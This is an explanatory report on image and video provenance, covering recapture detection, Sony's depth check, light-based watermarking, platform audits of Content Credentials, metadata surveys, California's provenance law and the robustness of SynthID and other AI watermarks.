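The gap between the phones came partly from the sensors. Reflections disturb the Samsung's type of sensor more easily, and the phone did especially badly on scenes that mixed real objects with cut-outs or screens. Depth resolution also mattered. When Liu and colleagues reduced the iPhone's depth readings to roughly the Samsung's resolution, the iPhone still caught 90.91% of re-recordings, but its false alarm rate rose to 17.78%. Many of the false alarms came from ordinary scenes made up mostly of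 flat surfaces.

The system also depends on the phones' depth sensors, which reach only about eight metres, ruling out most landscapes and many street scenes. At full detail, analysing an iPhone picture took an average of 69 seconds on a powerful workstation. A news agency could wait that long, but a social media platform would struggle to analyse every upload this way.

Some cameras can estimate depth without a separate sensor. In a dual-pixel sensor, each pixel has two halves that receive light through different sides of the lens, which gives two views about a millimetre apart. Near and distant objects shift by different amounts between these views. *Single-Shot Face Anti-Spoofing for Dual Pixel Camera* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to distinguish real faces from flat copies. The method probably suits portraits better than distant scenes, where the shifts are tiny.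 Focus distance can provide a cruder check, since a camera focused at two metres is unlikely to have photographed a real mountain.

*Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* (Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara, 2026) shows another advantage of dual pixels. Time-of-flight sensors usually work in infrared light, while the camera records visible light, and the researchers found that they could fool the two separately. They did this with portraits and video, and a version using printed pictures also got past detectors that look only at the image. A dual-pixel sensor measures colour and depth from the same light, so it doesn't have this weakness. In their experiments, a dual-pixel test caught every re-recording and rejected no genuine picture. The same team designed and tested this defence, so the result still needs to be confirmed by people trying to break it.

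Depth tests handle flat subjects unevenly. Liu and colleagues say that their system can't detect a re-recording of a doctored contract, because a contract is flat whether it is on a screen or a desk. The entries in the table follow from how each test works.

| What the camera photographs | Test for screen traces | Comparison of depth estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A street scene on a screen | Caught if the screen leaves traces | Caught if the screen is within range |
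| A doctored contract on a screen | Caught if the screen leaves traces | Passes |
| A real paper contract | Should pass | Should pass |
| A real poster of a street that fills the frame | Should pass | Flagged, although the photographer has faked nothing |
| Actors staging an event | Passes | Passes |

Insurers and courts handle many photographs of documents and would therefore depend mostly on screen traces, which Vinogradov found to be the least reliable kind of evidence on unfamiliar subjects.

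### Sony's check for a three-dimensional subject

Sony has built a depth check into ordinary cameras, which record depth information at the moment of exposure. The photographer uploads the picture, and Sony issues a web report that can state that the subject was three-dimensional rather than a photograph or screen. Sony had already offered the check to news organisations when it opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, according to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*.

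The signing licence costs $24.99 a year in the United States, and the free plan includes one report credit a month. Ten Sony models support the service. Individuals can use it only for still pictures, while news organisations have also been able to verify video since March 2026.

Sony doesn't seem to have published error rates for the check. Stout reports that the system may be unable to reach a decision in some conditions. This is better than guessing, but it leaves an honest photographer without a result to show. Photographers can choose which items appear in the report, though some are compulsory. If the depth result is optional, a report without it could mean that the check failed, that it reached no decision or that the photographer omitted it for another reason.

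Apple's fraud scoring may not check for photographs of screens. InfoQ reported that developers objected to reference images partly because someone could photograph a screen.

### Light that marks the scene

All of these tests rely on the camera, which the forger may own. *Noise-Coded Illumination for Forensic and Photometric Video Analysis* (Michael, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Cornell University that puts the evidence in the room's lighting instead. It varies a lamp's brightness slightly in a pattern that looks like random noise. Any camera that films the room records the pattern without special hardware.

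A simplified calculation shows how someone who knows the pattern can recover it. Suppose the brightness of one point in frame *t* is

*y*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *c*(*t*),

where *a* is the steady light, *c*(*t*) is the secret code, which switches between +1 and −1 and averages zero, and *b* is how strongly the lamp lights that point. Multiply each frame's brightness by the code and average over many frames. The steady part averages out to zero, and *b* remains. Doing this for every point gives a faint picture of the room as the coded lamp alone would light it.

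If a forger adds a person to the video, that person will be missing from the recovered picture or will look wrong in it. A forger who knows the method has to fake both the visible video and a matching hidden one, without knowing the code. TechRadar's *These scientists have a unique way of tackling video deepfakes* reports that each hidden picture is time-stamped and that the method works across different lighting, compression and camera movement. A fake filmed from a screen somewhere else would carry no valid code.

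Michael and colleagues recommend the method for events such as speeches and interviews, where the organisers control the lights but not the cameras. At these events a missing code would be strong evidence against a video, much like a missing signature on an election office's notices, but elsewhere it would mean nothing. A single still photograph also holds too little information for the method, since the calculation needs many frames.

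The organiser's control of the code creates a new conflict of interest. A politician's staff could confirm the flattering clips and decline to check the embarrassing ones. A broadcaster or court that held a copy of the code could prevent this.

*Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes a related design that switches LED lights between two colour mixtures 15 times a second. Both look white to people, but an ordinary video camera can record the difference, which can reveal that a video was not filmed where it was supposed to be. The paper also suggests that manufacturers build cameras that detect the signal and stop recording in restricted areas. Police could abuse this feature to stop witnesses from filming them.

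### Video and sound

Video gives a test more evidence than a single photograph does. Liu and colleagues suggest combining depth readings from successive frames with the phone's motion sensors, but they call their support for video preliminary and warn that a forger could use movement to strengthen the illusion. Audio is harder to protect. Playing back recorded speech needs no technical skill, according to *Uncovering the Deceptions* (2023), a survey of fake-speech detection. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) found that fake speech is harder for detectors to recognise after it has been played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Even a perfect test for loudspeakers would be of limited use, because honest recordings often capture sound from them, as when a reporter at the back of a hall records the speaker's voice from the public address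 system.

### What re-recording costs, and what no test catches

Defenders of signed media can fairly reply that re-recording takes effort. Software can produce thousands of fakes with little human involvement, while someone re-recording them has to set up a camera and a screen. This should considerably reduce the number of signed fakes, although Liu and colleagues consider the effort modest.

Traces also protect less well than they seem to, because forgers can adapt to a known detector. *Chimera* (Park, Vilesov and colleagues, 2025) showed in a laboratory that signed re-recordings could get past both recapture detectors and deepfake detectors with a high success rate. A camera maker can improve its test in later models, but may not be able to add new sensors to cameras it has already sold.

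A signed photograph of a screen resembles smuggled coltan with a genuine Rwandan tag, since both carry a real credential that misrepresents their origin. A laboratory can still test the ore months later, but the image on the screen disappears when the forger switches it off. The camera therefore has to collect its evidence at the moment of exposure, as Sony's does by recording depth. This data can't be added to a signed picture later.

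A staged scene passes all of these tests. Actors and props are three-dimensional and leave no screen traces, and the scene would carry the right code if the event's own organisers staged it. Sony acknowledges that Camera Verify does not verify claims about what a photo shows.

Most deceptive pictures don't need staging. Dufour and colleagues found that the most common trick was to put a false claim next to a picture, often an unaltered one, for example by describing a celebration as a riot. Some of these claims give the wrong date or place, and a signed record of when and where the camera took the picture could expose them. This may be the strongest reason to test for screens, because without such a test anyone can give an old picture a new, validly signed date by photographing it on a screen.

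## Platform audits: how often credentials survive posting

In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's newly released video app. They confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials that named OpenAI and identified the video as AI-generated, then posted it to eight large social platforms using the default settings. Every platform removed the credentials, according to *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, 2025). Only YouTube showed viewers any notice, a label reading "Altered or synthetic content" that didn't mention AI and appeared in the video's description, which people see only if they click through.

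OpenAI's record was true and its signature was valid, so the platforms lost accurate information. The test used only one clip, but a platform's servers process similar uploads the same way, so the result probably held for other Sora clips that month. It doesn't cover photographs, and a platform can change its software at any time.

### Counting labels instead of records

A platform can label a video as synthetic without keeping its signed record, so Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, counted labels. Over three weeks, its staff posted 516 AI-generated images and videos to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such material. The platforms labelled 169, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own AI tools.

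Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share than before.

| Date | Tester | Material | Platforms | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | The Washington Post | One Sora video | Eight | No platform kept the credentials, and one labelled the clip |
| October 2025 | Indicator | 516 posts with AI images or videos | Five | 33% labelled; the best platform, Pinterest, managed 55% |
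| March 2026 | Indicator | Over 200 AI images and videos | The same five | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images |
| June 2026 | AI Identifiers | Files signed to the C2PA standard | Nine | Three took in the signed files automatically |

The June test is the weakest evidence of the four. Rubinlake's consultancy page *Digital Provenance* summarises it without naming the platforms or giving the number of files. The page attributes the six failures to limits on file transfers, moderation procedures and old publishing systems that strip metadata. A platform can also accept a signed file without showing its provenance record to anyone.

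The March percentages mostly reflect which companies' marks each platform could read, so LinkedIn's two-in-three result is not the chance that its software would recognise any given AI picture. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, compared the results with how the three companies mark their output.

| Generator | How it marks its output | Platforms that recognised it in March 2026 |
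| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A simple C2PA manifest | LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube, every time |
| Google Gemini | A C2PA manifest that follows a different version of the standard | LinkedIn every time; Pinterest not at all |
| Meta AI | A tag in the file's ordinary photo metadata | Pinterest; Instagram for some images; LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube not at all |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each read the marks of two of the three companies, so both scored 67%, but they missed different files. If Indicator had used only OpenAI's tools, both would have scored 100%, and if it had used only Meta's, LinkedIn would have scored zero. A platform's real labelling rate therefore depends on which tools its users prefer and how many use tools that add no mark.

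Some AI content is never marked. When the Post ran its test, OpenAI offered developers a version of Sora that added neither the visible logo nor the credentials. Indicator also found that Meta, which has a seat on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to pictures from its AI site. The device used for uploading also affected the result.

IPTC suggests that every AI company add both kinds of mark, so that a platform that reads either kind can detect one. This would be easy to do, but Meta's kind has no signature, so anyone can add it to a real photograph or delete it from a fake.

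Companies prefer to report the total number of labels they have applied. TikTok announced in May 2024 that it was the first video platform to adopt Content Credentials, and it now says it has labelled over 3 billion videos as AI-generated by a combination of methods, according to the marketing firm Make Influence (2026). But in October 2025, Indicator found that TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool. A large count of labels doesn't show how many AI-generated videos the platform missed, just as ITSCI's count of reported incidents couldn't show how much smuggled ore got through.

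### How few published pictures carry a manifest

A platform can preserve a credential only if the picture had one when it arrived, and IPTC's monthly survey shows that few pictures do. Its crawler visits news sites around the world, picks up to 20 recent articles from each site, and inspects the main picture in each article.

In July 2026, the survey described in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) found manifests in 15 of 6,845 pictures, or 0.22%. By the run of 1 November, the share had risen to 0.54%, or about 40 of 7,350 pictures from 477 sites, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026). Part of the rise may come from changes in the list of sites, which has grown since the survey began.

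OpenAI had signed six of the July manifests, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and the design service Canva two. No camera maker had signed any, though the Adobe and Canva files might have contained an earlier manifest from a camera, because the survey records only the latest signer. Even so, a picture with a manifest on a news site at that time was more likely to have been made by AI than taken with a camera.

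If the July sample were random, finding no camera signatures in 6,845 pictures would put the true share below about 0.05%. The earlier example of a credential's value as evidence assumed that 1% of real photographs carried one, which would be at least 20 times too high. At such low coverage, a handful of dishonest cameras would make a camera credential worthless to a viewer who knows nothing else about the picture.

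The figure for FotoForensics, Neal Krawetz's photo analysis service, is lower. According to Goedecke, the service receives about a dozen signed pictures a week, or around 600 of the 900,000 it handles in a year (0.07%), and nearly all of the signed ones are AI-generated. The ratio is rough because the weekly count and the yearly total come from posts Krawetz wrote at different times.

An older post on Krawetz's blog, *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates*, put the total received by mid-2024 at over 2,500 pictures. At a dozen a week, that would have taken four years, longer than C2PA had existed, so the rate must have been higher for a while. None of the pictures had a certificate from a trusted issuer, but C2PA had no official trust list until 2025.

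Signed pictures are rare in both the FotoForensics and IPTC samples, but both figures should differ from the share across the whole internet, and it is hard to say in which direction. People probably send FotoForensics the pictures they find suspicious, while IPTC samples the pictures that professional publishers put at the top of articles.

IPTC campaigns for Content Credentials, so it has no obvious reason to publish a number this low unless that is what the crawler found. IPTC acknowledges in *About Metawatch* (2026) that a crawler that sees only the finished web page can't easily tell whether somebody stripped the manifest or nobody ever attached one.

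Data on older kinds of metadata suggest that stripping is a large part of the problem. News agencies have put captions and credits inside photo files for decades, yet 89.3% of the pictures sampled in September 2026 had no embedded metadata at all, up from the 80% that the company IMATAG found in 2018. The share with a credit or copyright notice barely moved, from 8% to 7.7%. Some publishers' pictures used to carry credits and no longer do, including those of The Washington Post, where the share fell from 31% in 2019 to zero.

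A few publishers have improved. USA Today had credits on none of its pictures in 2019 and on 74% to 95% of them in the 2026 surveys, so a large site can keep this information if it chooses to. But over four monthly runs in 2026, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and eighteen went from some to none.

IPTC's own site shows that the process is fragile even for an expert organisation. IPTC signs the pictures on its blog with a certificate from the official trust list, after going through C2PA's certification programme. In the November run, the crawler found manifests in four of the five pictures it checked. IPTC (2026) lists all four as failing validation, under a catch-all heading for failures other than changed pictures, expired certificates and untrusted issuers. It gives no cause, so the fault could lie with the pictures, the signing software or the crawler. A reader who ran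 the same check would see only that the news industry's standards body had published pictures with invalid credentials.

### Why platforms remove records

Only the platforms know why they handled credentials as they did in the audits. Meta, OpenAI, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond to the Post, while LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute Indicator's findings and said they were still working on labelling. Engineers and standards bodies have described three likely reasons.

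Re-encoding is one reason credentials don't survive posting. Platforms rarely show the file a user uploads. They make smaller, more compressed copies for different screens, and the software often saves only the picture. Content delivery networks, the companies that keep copies of web pages near readers, can do the same automatically. Copying the old manifest across wouldn't help, because resizing breaks the hard binding. This probably happened to one of the 15 pictures in IPTC's July count, whose manifest survived but no longer matched the picture.

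The C2PA standard allows a platform to sign a new manifest for its own copy, but the platform would have to do this for every size of every picture.

File size is another reason. Goedecke estimates that a manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file. For a platform that receives a billion pictures a day, an extra 50 kilobytes per picture would add up to 50 terabytes a day, or about 18 petabytes a year, before counting backups or resized copies. C2PA lets a file carry only a link to a manifest stored elsewhere, but someone still has to store the manifest. A large platform could afford this, but few users have asked for credentials.

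The last reason is privacy, which stripping can help protect. Ordinary photo metadata can reveal where somebody lives, and a manifest can reveal more because it may identify the software, the device and sometimes the person. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker installs editing software that supports C2PA because distributors require it, and enters the name, email address and country requested during setup. Later she wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. A platform that strips all metadata would unintentionally protect her. According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA acknowledges in its own analysis of possible harms that the technology could cause people to lose control of their personal information and could help suppress speech.

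C2PA's standard lets an editor remove one sensitive detail and keep the rest of the record, but few tools support this well. IPTC's FAQ (2026) therefore advises news publishers to remove all earlier credentials from a picture before publication and sign a new manifest containing only what they are willing to vouch for. This is sensible advice for protecting sources, but readers of the published picture will find only the publisher's signature. The camera's signature then helps only the picture editor who received the original file, however well the camera resists tampering.

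### A label without the record behind it

LinkedIn puts a small "cr" icon on pictures with valid Content Credentials, and users can click it to see which tool made the picture and who owned the signing certificate. But according to IPTC, the picture LinkedIn displays has no manifest, so users can't check a saved copy with another validator.

This is possible because a platform needs the manifest only once. When a file arrives, the server can read the manifest, check the signature, and save the result in the platform's database. It then makes smaller copies without the manifest and discards the rest. Whenever someone views the post, the platform uses the saved result to show the label next to the picture.

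The platform's label may be enough for most viewers, since few would ever open a validator. But viewers have to trust the platform's check, and public validators already disagree about the same files. The label also stays on the platform, so a video downloaded from one site and reposted on another arrives with no provenance information.

Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity and has been central to C2PA, told Indicator in October 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes keep it for internal use instead of displaying it. He expected more of them to display it in the following months. Four of the five platforms labeled more files by March, though two of those four still missed at least half of Indicator's files.

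### Recovering the record from the picture itself

IPTC responds to complaints about stripping by saying that C2PA metadata is "removable by design". Many tools remove metadata for legitimate reasons, and IPTC thinks metadata that nobody could remove might cause compatibility problems and take control away from users. It recommends soft bindings for publishers who can't prevent their metadata from being removed. The US National Security Agency and its partner agencies also recommend them in their guidance on "Durable Content Credentials", which combine a signed manifest with a watermark and a fingerprint (NSA, 2025).

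The lookup works as it did for Alice's photograph. Before posting, the publisher adds a watermark or computes a fingerprint, using a method on C2PA's approved list, and stores a copy of the manifest in an online database, preferably with a thumbnail of the picture. A validator can later use the watermark or fingerprint to fetch that manifest. The original hash no longer matches because the platform changed the file, so checking that the manifest belongs to the picture requires comparing the picture with the thumbnail.

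Most watermarking systems are trade secrets, because anyone who knows how a watermark works can remove it. A validator therefore can't tell whose watermark to look for in an unknown picture, and C2PA's standard directs it to query every registered system in turn. IPTC describes a possible shortcut, in which the publisher adds a second, openly documented watermark, such as Adobe's TrustMark, that only identifies the system holding the record. Since the open watermark is easy to remove, it protects against careless platforms but not forgers. C2PA has included the shortcut in its implementation guidance but not yet in the standard's requirements.

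With fingerprints, the main risk is a wrong match. Each search compares one picture with every picture in the database, so the expected number of false matches is the number of stored pictures times the chance that a given picture matches by accident. If that chance is one in 100 million, a newspaper archive of a million pictures would produce a false match in about one search in 100, while a shared database of a billion would return about ten for every search. A stricter test would reduce that number, but it would also miss more of the cropped and compressed copies the system is meant to recognise.

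The thumbnail comparison catches most accidental matches, since unrelated pictures usually look different. It works less well when the pictures are alike, such as those taken by two photographers standing side by side at a press conference. It can also miss small edits. Removing a wallet from a photograph, as in the *Scoop* example, may leave the fingerprint almost unchanged, and a reader may not notice from the thumbnail that the wallet is missing. The search would then attach a genuine record to a doctored picture.

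Some watermarks can be detected without looking up a record in a database. OpenAI now adds SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, to its images alongside the signed manifest, and has previewed a public tool that checks an uploaded picture for both. OpenAI had not made its detector public when the Post tested Sora a few months earlier. This kind of watermark can show that OpenAI's model produced an image, but it doesn't recover the full record. In August 2026, Indicator looked for public detectors from thirteen AI companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of the detectors.

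The two signals can conflict. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that one picture can have both a valid manifest that attributes it to a human author and a watermark that marks it as AI-generated. Both checks pass because neither depends on the other's result. A platform that reads only the manifest would label such a picture as human work. A platform that read both could at least flag the conflict, but the March audit suggests that most platforms still had trouble reading even one kind of mark reliably.

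Recovery also depends on somebody looking for the record. The platform tests counted labels and surviving manifests, but nobody seems to have published a test of how often ordinary readers can recover a lost record.

### How viewers read a missing or broken credential

IPTC hopes that the absence of C2PA metadata will one day be "signal enough" that content might not be trustworthy. This is hard to reconcile with its defence of removal. If honest tools and cautious publishers routinely strip records, a missing one can't be a reliable warning, as explained earlier using likelihood ratios. The hope could come true only if removal became rare, or if recovery worked so well that a missing manifest no longer mattered.

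Today the more common mistake is probably to assume that unlabelled media is not AI-generated. Google cites research on this "implied truth effect", which occurs when a site labels only AI-generated content. A platform that labels two-thirds of synthetic videos therefore helps viewers of those videos but may make the remaining third more convincing. Maurice Jakesch of Bauhaus University in Weimar similarly warned, in response to Indicator's results, that incomplete labelling could have unexpected effects on trust. On the Pixel 10, Google stopped sorting pictures into AI and not AI, and instead separates those with verifiable proof of how they were made from those without it.

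Labels seem to work when they appear. Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that an AI label was effective at informing people that content was fake. IPTC lists a Media Futures study of 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. According to its title, C2PA labels increase trust in digital news platforms. That is encouraging for publishers who sign honestly, but the label would probably also increase trust in a fake signed by a genuine phone. In *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a commentary that Rubinlake cites, the US research institute RAND warns against promising more security than provenance systems can deliver.

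A broken credential may be worse than none, because most people would naturally read "invalid" as a verdict on the picture, while an expert might suspect an expired certificate or a software fault. Arizona's election image failed validation a year after signing although nobody had changed it, and IPTC's four blog pictures failed for a reason its survey doesn't record. Since a platform can't always be sure why a check failed, it would probably do less harm by describing the cause when it knows it than by showing a red warning.

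### California's deadline

C2PA's supporters ask for patience. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* (Content Authenticity Initiative, 2026) describes open, cross-industry standards as a deliberately hard path that takes longer than building one company's product, and says the approach began to show visible results in 2025. TikTok's joining the steering committee in July 2026, which C2PA (2026) announced as a step towards worldwide adoption, fits that account. But committee membership has so far been a poor guide to what a platform does with an upload. Google, Meta and Microsoft were already members when their platforms removed the credentials from the Post's video.

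IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will. California will legally require large online platforms to handle provenance data from 1 January 2027, under amendments to the state's AI Transparency Act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. As signed, the amendments require platforms to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when it indicates that AI made or altered something or that a camera captured it, and let users inspect it. Platforms also must not knowingly strip this data where keeping it is technically feasible. The act's requirement for new cameras and phones takes effect in 2028.

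The duty not to strip credentials matters most here, because it would bar platforms from reading a manifest, showing a label and discarding the rest, as LinkedIn does with pictures. The phrase "technically feasible" leaves platforms room to argue about storage and re-encoding, though USA Today's credits and C2PA's provision for re-signing resized copies would make that argument harder. The law can't restore records that a user removed before uploading, and it doesn't require anyone to attach accurate ones. The European Union's marking duties apply more to AI companies than to platforms.

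David Evan Harris, who helped write the California act, said that Indicator's results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Harris has an interest in that conclusion, but the Post's test is easy to repeat with one marked video and eight accounts. From January, a platform that strips the record will also have to explain why to a regulator.

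## Watermark experiments: images, audio and video

Cameras sign pictures to certify that they are real, whereas an AI generator adds a watermark, a hidden signal that lets a detector later recognise its output as synthetic. The entry point is then the generator rather than the camera, and the first entry is "this model made this picture".

The generator has advantages as an entry point. A company such as Google runs its image models on its own servers, where users can't tamper with them as Buchanan tampered with a Pixel. The company also has little reason to mark pictures that its models didn't make. But it may have reasons to leave the mark off pictures they did make, and a forger can choose another generator.

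### How SynthID marks a picture

The most widely used watermark of this kind is SynthID, which Google announced in August 2023. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural-network programs, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture. The decoder later scores how likely a picture is to contain the mark, without needing the original or the prompt. The decoder can also read a payload, a short string of bits that can show, for example, which model made the picture.

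Google has not published the networks themselves, but an older and simpler kind of watermark shows the principle. Let *x*ᵢ be the brightness of pixel *i*, on a scale from 0 to 255, and let *c*ᵢ be a secret pattern of +1s and −1s in equal numbers. The generator adds the pattern to the picture, so each published pixel is *y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ. The detector multiplies each pixel by the pattern and averages over all *N* pixels. Because *c*ᵢ² is always 1, the result is

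average of *c*ᵢ*y*ᵢ = (average of *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ) + 1.

The original picture is unrelated to the secret pattern, so its part of the sum nearly cancels out, leaving a random error of about σ ÷ √*N*, where σ measures how much the brightness varies across the picture. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with σ = 50, the error is about 50 ÷ 512, or 0.1. An unmarked picture therefore scores close to 0 and a marked one close to 1, which is ten times the typical error, even though marking changes no pixel by more than one step in 255.

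Cropping or resizing breaks this simple scheme because the pixels no longer line up with the pattern. Neural networks can learn watermarks that tolerate such shifts and place the pixel changes where people are least likely to notice them.

Watermark designers still have to trade off how well a mark hides, how much damage it survives and how many bits it carries. Gowal and colleagues prioritized picture quality because teams that build image models want to release their best-looking work and may treat watermarking as an afterthought.

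### Who uses it

Google's services had watermarked over ten billion images and video frames when that paper appeared in October 2025. A year later, Google put the total at more than 180 billion pieces of content, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Google may have counted videos differently in the two totals, so the growth could be more or less than eighteenfold.

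Other companies have adopted SynthID instead of promoting rival marks. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced it for images in May and for audio in July. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* also lists the chip maker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao as partners, "and soon, Apple". Apple (2026) announced in June that its Image Playground app would add the hidden mark to every picture it generates. According to eWeek's *Apple's Image Playground Gets Its Biggest AI Upgrade Yet*, Apple says the mark also applies to photographs edited with AI in its Photos app. Apple's newest iPhones can also sign real photographs, so the company now has a system at each entry point.

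On 7 October 2026 Google gave the public access to a detector that journalists and other testers had already been using (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The detector checks an uploaded image, video or sound file for a mark from Google or a partner. Google deletes the upload after giving the result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Someone with a leaked picture may not want to send it to Google. Manifests have an advantage here because software on the reader's own computer can check their signatures.

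A positive result is informative, but a clean scan means only that the detector found no mark from the companies it covers. For this reason, OpenAI's tool gives no firm conclusion when it finds no mark.

### Compression, cropping and screenshots

Gowal and colleagues tested how well watermarks survive ordinary handling by marking 10,000 photographs, altering them in 30 common ways and counting how many marks the detector still found. They ran the test once with changes of random strength and once with every change at its harshest setting. They compared SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, with seven watermarks from other developers. They set each watermark's detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the harshest changes.

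The table gives the share of watermarked images that the detector detected, for four of the eight watermarks. WAM and VideoSeal come from Meta, and StegaStamp is an academic method. "Moved or reshaped" covers what the paper calls spatial changes.

| Watermark | All changes, random strength | All changes, harshest | Several changes at once, harshest | Moved or reshaped, harshest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
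| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.7% | 98% | 99.97% |
| WAM | 91% | 83% | 56% | 76% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 89% | 77% | 31% | 52% |
| StegaStamp | 72% | 67% | 27% | 16% |

Each kind of change on its own barely affected SynthID-O. Combined changes were harder for it, and they resemble what happens when someone screenshots a picture, crops it and posts it on a platform that compresses it again. Google was benchmarking its own product and set the severity of the "harshest" tests, but a favourable choice of tests alone would not easily explain the large gap between SynthID-O and the others.

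Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to check most of the content that people share on the web. Even at a 0.1% false alarm rate, a platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag a million of them. Google could set a stricter threshold for such uses, but the detector would then miss a few more marked pictures.

At the benchmark's settings, a positive result is strong evidence that a single picture is watermarked, because it is about 1,000 times as likely for a watermarked picture as for one without a watermark. If a viewer first thought there was a 1% chance that the picture came from a generator that adds the watermark, a positive result would raise that to about 91%.

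An outside experiment on a different watermark also found that marks survive routine handling. Nemecek and colleagues put Meta's Pixel Seal, which carries 256 bits, into 500 AI-generated images and recovered an average of 99.9% of the bits from the unaltered images. They then compressed the images, cropped and resized them, or simulated a screenshot by shrinking, compressing and enlarging them. After these changes, the lowest recovery from any image was 90% of its bits.

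A mark counted as present if at least 75% of its 256 bits were right. An unmarked image should match about half the bits by chance, and the unmarked images matched 50.2% on average. If each bit matches like a fair coin toss, the chance of at least 192 matches is below one in a quadrillion, so accidental matches are not a practical concern with this mark, provided the detector looks for one known set of bits.

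Both teams made all their changes in software. A photograph of a screen combines tilt, blur, colour shifts and the screen's own pattern, so it is probably closest to the changes in the column where the other marks did worst. Surviving a camera is also different from surviving a crop. StegaStamp was designed to survive being printed and photographed, yet it caught only 16% of pictures after the harshest spatial changes. SynthID's cropping results therefore make it plausible that its mark would survive a second camera, but they don't measure this.

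### Deliberate removal

Deliberate attacks remove watermarks much more effectively than the accidental damage of ordinary handling. Nemecek and colleagues recount that in a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, the winning team removed a variety of image watermarks while keeping the pictures' quality high. Microsoft cites that work and a similar experiment on speech as examples of near-perfect removal with little loss of quality. These results don't establish how often such attacks would succeed against SynthID. According to EBU Spotlight, a guide for journalists from the European Broadcasting Union, internet users have built tools that supposedly remove it.

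A public detector probably makes watermarks easier to remove, since anyone can check whether an attempt has worked. Microsoft therefore advised companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before making their detectors public. According to Rijo, Google's terms bar bulk queries, which should slow down automated attempts but not a patient person working on one important picture. However, a detector that only Google can use does not help readers check media they are unsure about.

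Better engineering may not settle this contest. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under two assumptions, nobody can build a strong watermark, meaning one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without noticeably damaging the content. A weak watermark only has to survive a stated list of changes, which is what Google's benchmark tests.

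The assumptions concern what the attacker has:

- a way to judge whether an output is still a good answer to the original prompt
- a way to make small random changes that often keep the quality, and that can eventually lead from one good output to almost any other.

The proof relies on a useful detector rarely flagging unmarked content. Marked outputs must therefore be a small fraction of all the good outputs that could answer a prompt. If an attacker keeps making small changes and rejects any that lower the quality, the result is eventually a good output that no longer depends on the original. It is then no more likely to trigger the detector than content that never had a mark, so a detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate should catch about 0.1% of these altered outputs. The attacker doesn't need the secret key, or even to know which watermark the generator used.

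Zhang and colleagues tried this on three text watermarks. The detector's average scores were 3.5 to 8.2 standard deviations above chance before the attack and 0.7 to 1.6 after it, below the usual cut-off of 1.645. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the altered ones, but that comparison left out the attempts that failed to remove the mark. They also report removing two image watermarks with minor loss of quality.

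The strongest objection to the theorem is that the attacker may end up with a different picture, because the proof guarantees only an output of equal quality for the prompt. This matters to an attacker who needs one particular scene, though not to one who just needs another pleasant landscape. Zhang and colleagues could reply that a forger can write the scene's details into the prompt. Each added detail leaves the attack fewer good outputs to move between, but it also leaves the generator less freedom to hide a mark. If only one output would do, the generator couldn't mark it at all. Photographs contain so many pixels that generators are unlikely to get close to that limit.

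Another answer, from Gowal and colleagues, is to accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the important attacks difficult and expensive. The theorem's attacker is efficient in the mathematical sense, but the number of steps it needs depends on how quickly small changes lead to very different outputs, which varies with the kind of content. Zhang and colleagues agree that weak watermarks are worth having, because they can make misinformation more expensive or inconvenient to produce. But they doubt that a mark will "foil a determined attacker", and they expect attackers to gain ground as AI improves, because better models are also better judges of quality.

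A separate proof by Zhao and colleagues may matter more for SynthID. Zhang and colleagues describe it as covering watermarks that make a limited change to a finished image, which is how SynthID's image encoder works.

### Marks on real photographs

The motive for forging an AI watermark is to discredit a real photograph, such as a picture of police violence, by making it look AI-generated. In Microsoft's comparison of methods, signed manifests resist forgery but watermarks do not. Nemecek and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers transplanted watermarks, mainly open-source ones, from one picture to another.

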